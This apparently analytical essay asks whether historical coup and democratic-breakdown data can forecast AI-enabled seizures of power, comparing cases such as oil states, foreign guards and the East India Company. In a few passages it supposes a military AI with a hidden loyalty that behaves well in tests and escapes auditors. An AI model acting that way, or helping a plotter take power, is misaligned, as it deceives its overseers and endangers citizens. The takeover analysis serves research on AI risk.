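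Their general method is to draw a diagram of the causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Anyone who leaves a mechanism unmarked is claiming that it works the same way in both. If every mechanism is marked, no finding carries over. Someone who wants to use the record of coups to forecast AI risk therefore has to name the mechanisms that AI does not change. Forecasters also have weaker evidence than the researchers in Los Angeles, because nobody has run a randomised trial of coups.

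Another difficulty is what philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. To show that two cases are similar enough, a researcher may have to learn so much about the new case that the old one becomes redundant. Somebody who knew how an automated army would behave in a constitutional crisis would hardly need to study past coups. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) discusses a solution proposed by the philosopher Daniel Steel, which is to compare the two cases only at a late stage that any effect has to pass through. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould, causes liver cancer in some animals. Steel argues that scientists could judge whether it does so in humans by checking a late step in how the body processes it, without tracing all the earlier ones.

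In the late stage of an abrupt seizure by force, armed people have to act on the plotter's order. Yoon's attempt in South Korea stalled at that stage. Machines would change it, so past success rates shouldn't carry over to a president who commands machines. A gradual takeover has to pass through legislators' votes and elections, so more of the record should apply while people still cast those votes.

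Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method works for predictions. People had already been exposed to aflatoxin, so scientists had human data to compare. But if nobody has ever handed out mosquito nets in a country, its health statistics can't show whether people would sleep under them or fish with them. Likewise, data on human armies can't show how armies of machines would behave. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately, such as by trying the nets' insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents how they would use a net.

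Researchers could gather similar evidence about coups by testing whether a military AI system refuses an unlawful order and asking officers what they would do if it obeyed. The results would be evidence about the stage that matters most, though imperfect, since officers may misjudge themselves and a system with a hidden loyalty might behave well in a test.

### Separating attempts from success

One way to save part of the record is to use it only to estimate how often people try to seize power, and to judge separately how often they would succeed with AI. This has some appeal because the motives predate AI. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu, 2024) lists personal ambition, a professed national interest and self-preservation. Idi Amin, for example, took power in Uganda in 1971 when President Obote was trying to remove him from his command. A president who expects to be prosecuted after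 leaving office has a similar reason to stay, with or without AI.

People are more likely to attempt a coup when they expect to succeed. Zhu counts 491 coup attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years, a rate of about 4%, and about half of them succeeded. Plotters who fail often face prison, exile or death, so he infers that they choose their moments carefully. He couldn't observe their expectations, so he used regime type as a stand-in for the chance of success. Military regimes were much more prone to coups than dominant-party regimes. That fits his theory, though officers in military regimes may simply be more ambitious.

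Research on "coup-proofing", the measures rulers take against their own armies, supports the same conclusion. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* distinguishes measures that make a coup harder to organise, such as balancing rival forces against each other, from measures that make soldiers less willing to attempt one, such as giving them more resources. The second kind can backfire, because a better-equipped army is more capable of a coup. In his dissertation, Powell found that coup-proofing prevents coups. If coup-proofing works partly by making success less likely, AI that makes success more likely should lead to more attempts.

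An invented example shows how much this matters. In 100 country-years, a coup would have a 50% chance of success in four and a 5% chance in the other 96. Plotters try whenever the chance is at least 40%, and only then. The record shows four attempts and, on average, two successes, much like the real record. If AI then raises the chance of success from 5% to 50% in twenty of the other 96 country-years, there will be 24 attempts and about 12 successes.

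The risk has risen sixfold, although half of attempts still succeed. A forecaster who kept the old rate of attempts and assumed that AI would make every attempt succeed would have expected the risk only to double.

For leaders who are already in office, there is even less room for the success rate to rise. Zhu also counted 110 attempted "autocoups", in which leaders refuse to leave when their term ends, between 1945 and 2024. Of these, 87 (79%) succeeded. Even if AI made every attempt succeed, the number of successes would rise by only about a quarter unless more leaders tried. Many of these leaders ran autocracies or weak democracies, where staying on was fairly easy. In a rich, old democracy, AI would probably have most of its effect by tempting leaders who would otherwise not have tried.

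The record can still provide a minimum for how many people want to seize power. Everyone who tried presumably wanted to, and some who didn't try may have wanted to but seen no way to do it. Of the eleven sitting US presidents who have lost a general election, only Donald Trump tried to overturn the result. The other ten may have accepted defeat on principle or because they had no realistic alternative. Their restraint is reassuring about a president with an automated army only if it was principled. If many leaders are opportunists, as Forethought guesses, their restraint is less reassuring.

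Some of the record on keeping power has the same weakness. On AXRP, Tom Davidson mentions soldiers in Ghana who seized power but later handed it back to a more democratic government because many parts of society were unhappy with how they ran the country. He thinks powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation the soldiers needed. If so, how often past juntas gave up power is a poor guide to how often a junta with AI would.

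### Cases with the same cause

Forecasters usually look for countries that resemble the United States in wealth or age. They could instead look for past rulers who needed few people's cooperation, as a plotter using AI would. These cases would seem unrelated, but they might share the cause that matters for AI-enabled takeovers.

Oil states are the best-studied example. A government funded by oil doesn't have to bargain with citizens over taxes, and it can use the money to buy support or pay for repression. According to von Knebel, the Gulf states have stayed authoritarian as they grew rich partly because oil wealth is hard to move abroad. Several Gulf states also rely on foreign workers for most private-sector labour. Those workers can't vote and can be sent home, which makes them a partial precedent for a workforce of machines.

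Treisman included oil and gas income per head in some of his survival models. In the Freedom House data, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of this income multiplied the hazard of losing the "free" rating by 1.35. Doubling the income would raise the hazard by about 23%, and a tenfold increase would double it. The effect wasn't statistically significant in the other four series. The estimated multipliers were 1.17 for Polity, 1.13 for the Lexical Index, 0.98 for V-Dem's electoral democracies and 1.31, with a very wide margin of error, for its liberal democracies.

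He suggests that oil may have become harmful to democracy mainly since the 1970s, the period the Freedom House data cover. This is plausible because many governments took over their oil industries around then and began to receive much more of the revenue. But the evidence is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, reported in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals did not generally promote dictatorship.

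If income from AI affected politics as oil does, a tenfold increase in that income would raise the American hazard on the Freedom House measure from 0.6% to 1.2% a year, and the thirty-year risk from 16.5% to about 30%. That increase is substantial, but it is for a milder event than a seizure of power, and there are reasons to doubt the comparison with oil. In the same model, a one-unit rise in state capacity cuts the hazard by 70%, and AI might raise state capacity too. Also, Norway was a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. The United States in an AI boom would be more like Norway than like a monarchy that became rich before it had elections.

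Oil also doesn't solve the plotter's main problem, because an oil-rich president still needs soldiers. Cases where rulers relied on hired or foreign troops are a better test. In early 2011 the armies of Tunisia and Egypt declined to save their presidents from mass protests. Bahrain's king had many foreign recruits in his security forces, and Saudi and Emirati forces came to support him. His government cleared the main protest camp within days and survived.

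Bahrain's case fits the idea that rulers are safer when their soldiers have no ties to the crowd. But Bahrain was also a monarchy, and its ruling family and most of the protesters belonged to different branches of Islam, so the origin of the troops wasn't the only difference. Foreign guards have also failed to save rulers. Louis XVI's Swiss Guards fought for him at the Tuileries palace in August 1792, and hundreds of them died, but the assembly suspended him the same day.

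Rulers with foreign protectors also needed less support at home, but they depended on the protector instead. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and another in Hungary in 1956. In 1989 Moscow declined to intervene, and communist governments fell across the region within months. A president whose army runs on one company's AI might depend on that company in a similar way, unless he controlled the systems.

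The East India Company is the obvious precedent for a company that seizes power. At Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 of its troops defeated an army of perhaps 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Eight years later the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men.

The East India Company's conquests in India show that a private firm can take over a large territory, which no dataset of coups or democratic breakdowns would suggest. But the company needed a great deal of cooperation. One of the Bengal ruler's commanders had agreed to betray him and held his troops back at Plassey, and most of the company's soldiers were Indian. When many of them rebelled in 1857, the company nearly lost northern India, and the British government took over its territories the next year. The company conquered places far from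 home and never tried to seize Britain, whose navy and parliament it depended on. An AI company plotting against its own government would be in a very different position.

These cases are useful for showing whether something can happen, but less useful for estimating how often it does. There is no list of all the rulers who relied on hired troops, and the examples that come to mind are the dramatic ones. A researcher could build a list by fixing a rule in advance, such as including every ruler since 1800 whose palace guard was mostly foreign, and then count how many fell. Even that would give a rate for rulers who needed fewer people, or different people, while an AI-enabled coup might need almost none.

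King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, explain why the step from few to none is risky. They fit a straight line and a curve to the same simulated data. The two are almost indistinguishable where there are data but give very different predictions further from the data. King and Zeng prove that the further a question lies from the data, the more the answer can depend on the choice of model.

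King and Zeng illustrate this with foreign aid after natural disasters. Someone who knows how much aid countries receive after one disaster and after three can make a reasonable guess about two, but a guess about four is much less secure. Likewise, the records of past rulers who needed half an army, or a small hired one, support a guess about cases in between. A ruler who needs no soldiers at all is outside that range. A better statistical model won't help, because nobody can use the existing data to determine which model is right for such a case. King and Zeng conclude that some questions can't be answered reliably from some datasets.

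### The years before machines replace soldiers

The historical record is most useful for the years before AI can replace soldiers and officials. Until then, a plotter needs much the same people as past plotters did, so Treisman's condition that current mechanisms persist is roughly met. If that kind of AI is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next thirty years, the average wait is fifteen years. At the hazard of 0.04% a year that Treisman estimates from Polity data, the chance of an American breakdown in fifteen years is about 0.6%. A forecaster can use history for that part of the estimate, adjusting it upward for the recent fall in the country's democracy scores.

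The historical rate can serve as a minimum for the later years too only if AI doesn't make seizures of power rarer overall. AI might make coups by officers rarer if governments use it to watch their armies. Takeovers by sitting leaders made up 49% of past breakdowns on Polity's measure, so a more cautious minimum would count only those. That would be about half the usual rate, or 0.6% over thirty years instead of 1.2%. Even this would be too high if courts and legislatures gained more from AI than presidents did.

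History can also be used to check forecasts made by other methods. If present-day AI gave every rich, old democracy a 5% yearly risk of a successful AI-enabled seizure of power, thirty such countries would have, on average, between four and five seizures in three years. The chance of seeing none would be only about 1%, assuming the countries are independent. With a yearly risk of 0.5%, that chance would be 64%, so seeing none is little evidence against the lower estimate. The check can therefore rule out alarming claims about present-day AI but not moderate ones, and it doesn't apply to claims about much stronger AI.

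Forecasters who reason through the steps of a plot can test their method in a similar way, by applying it to a seizure without AI and comparing the answer with the record. If the method gives 15% for the United States over thirty years, where Treisman's Polity and V-Dem models give 1% or 2%, it probably also exaggerates the risk with AI. Davidson's estimate of 2% for existing political trends passes this test.

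The weakness of relying on the early years is that their end will not be obvious. An army could automate gradually, and exclusive access to very capable AI could matter before robots can guard buildings. A forecaster who plans to use the old rate for now should therefore decide in advance what would make them stop. One reasonable sign would be an army deploying machines that can hold a building and detain people without soldiers present. Another would be a single company or government office having far better AI than anyone else for months at a time.

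### Giving novelty a weight

Somebody who can't decide whether history applies can use both answers. If *w* is the probability that it doesn't apply, *H* is the risk if it does and *N* is the risk if it doesn't, the overall risk is

(1 − *w*) × *H* + *w* × *N*

For the United States over thirty years, *H* could be the 1.2% from Treisman's Polity model. If the forecaster sets *N* at 20% and *w* at 0.3, both invented values, the result is 6.8%. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

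| Change | Risk if history applies | Risk if it doesn't | Weight on "doesn't" | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.2% | 20% | 0.3 | 6.8% |
| Halve the historical figure | 0.6% | 20% | 0.3 | 6.4% |
| Use Treisman's V-Dem figure | 2.1% | 20% | 0.3 | 7.5% |
| Halve the other figure | 1.2% | 10% | 0.3 | 3.8% |
| Give novelty less weight | 1.2% | 20% | 0.1 | 3.1% |

Halving the historical figure barely changes the answer, while halving the 20% figure nearly halves it. The historical part would contribute less than one percentage point even if it were exactly right. With these figures, the second part of the formula contributes more than the first once *w* exceeds about 6%. So a forecaster who gives novelty even modest weight gains little from settling whether Polity or V-Dem measures democracy better. Evidence about who would command an automated army, or whether auditors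 could find a hidden loyalty, would help much more because it bears on the 20% figure.

The ordinary weighted average, which gives 6.8%, follows from the rules of probability because "history applies" and "history doesn't apply" are two possible states of the world. Some forecasters instead average the logarithms of the odds, which would give 2.9%. That can be a sensible way to pool several people's opinions, but it is the wrong method for this problem.

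The weighted average is only as reliable as its three inputs, though, and two of them come from judgement. Someone who finds 6.8% too alarming can lower *w* until the result looks reasonable. The split into two states is also crude. History might apply well to gradual takeovers and hardly at all to abrupt ones, and each would then need its own calculation.

Experience would correct a bad choice of *w* only slowly. Spread evenly, a 20% risk over thirty years is about 0.7% a year. After ten years with strong AI and no seizure in the United States, a forecaster who started with *w* at 0.3 should lower it only to about 0.29. If thirty similar countries all went the same ten years without a seizure, and their risks were independent, *w* should fall to about 0.05. Their risks probably wouldn't be independent, since many of the countries would be using the same few AI systems.

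The historical rate matters more when it is high. If the 2025 fall in the American democracy score has raised the risk without AI to about 7%, as Treisman's V-Dem model implies, the overall risk becomes 10.9%, and the historical rate accounts for nearly half of it. For a democracy picked at random, *H* is about 31% on Polity's measure. With *N* at 40% and *w* still at 0.3, the overall risk is 34%. Halving *H* would lower that to 23%, and halving *N* would lower it to 28%. Better historical data would therefore improve a forecast for a typical democracy much more than one for a country as safe as the United States was in 2018.
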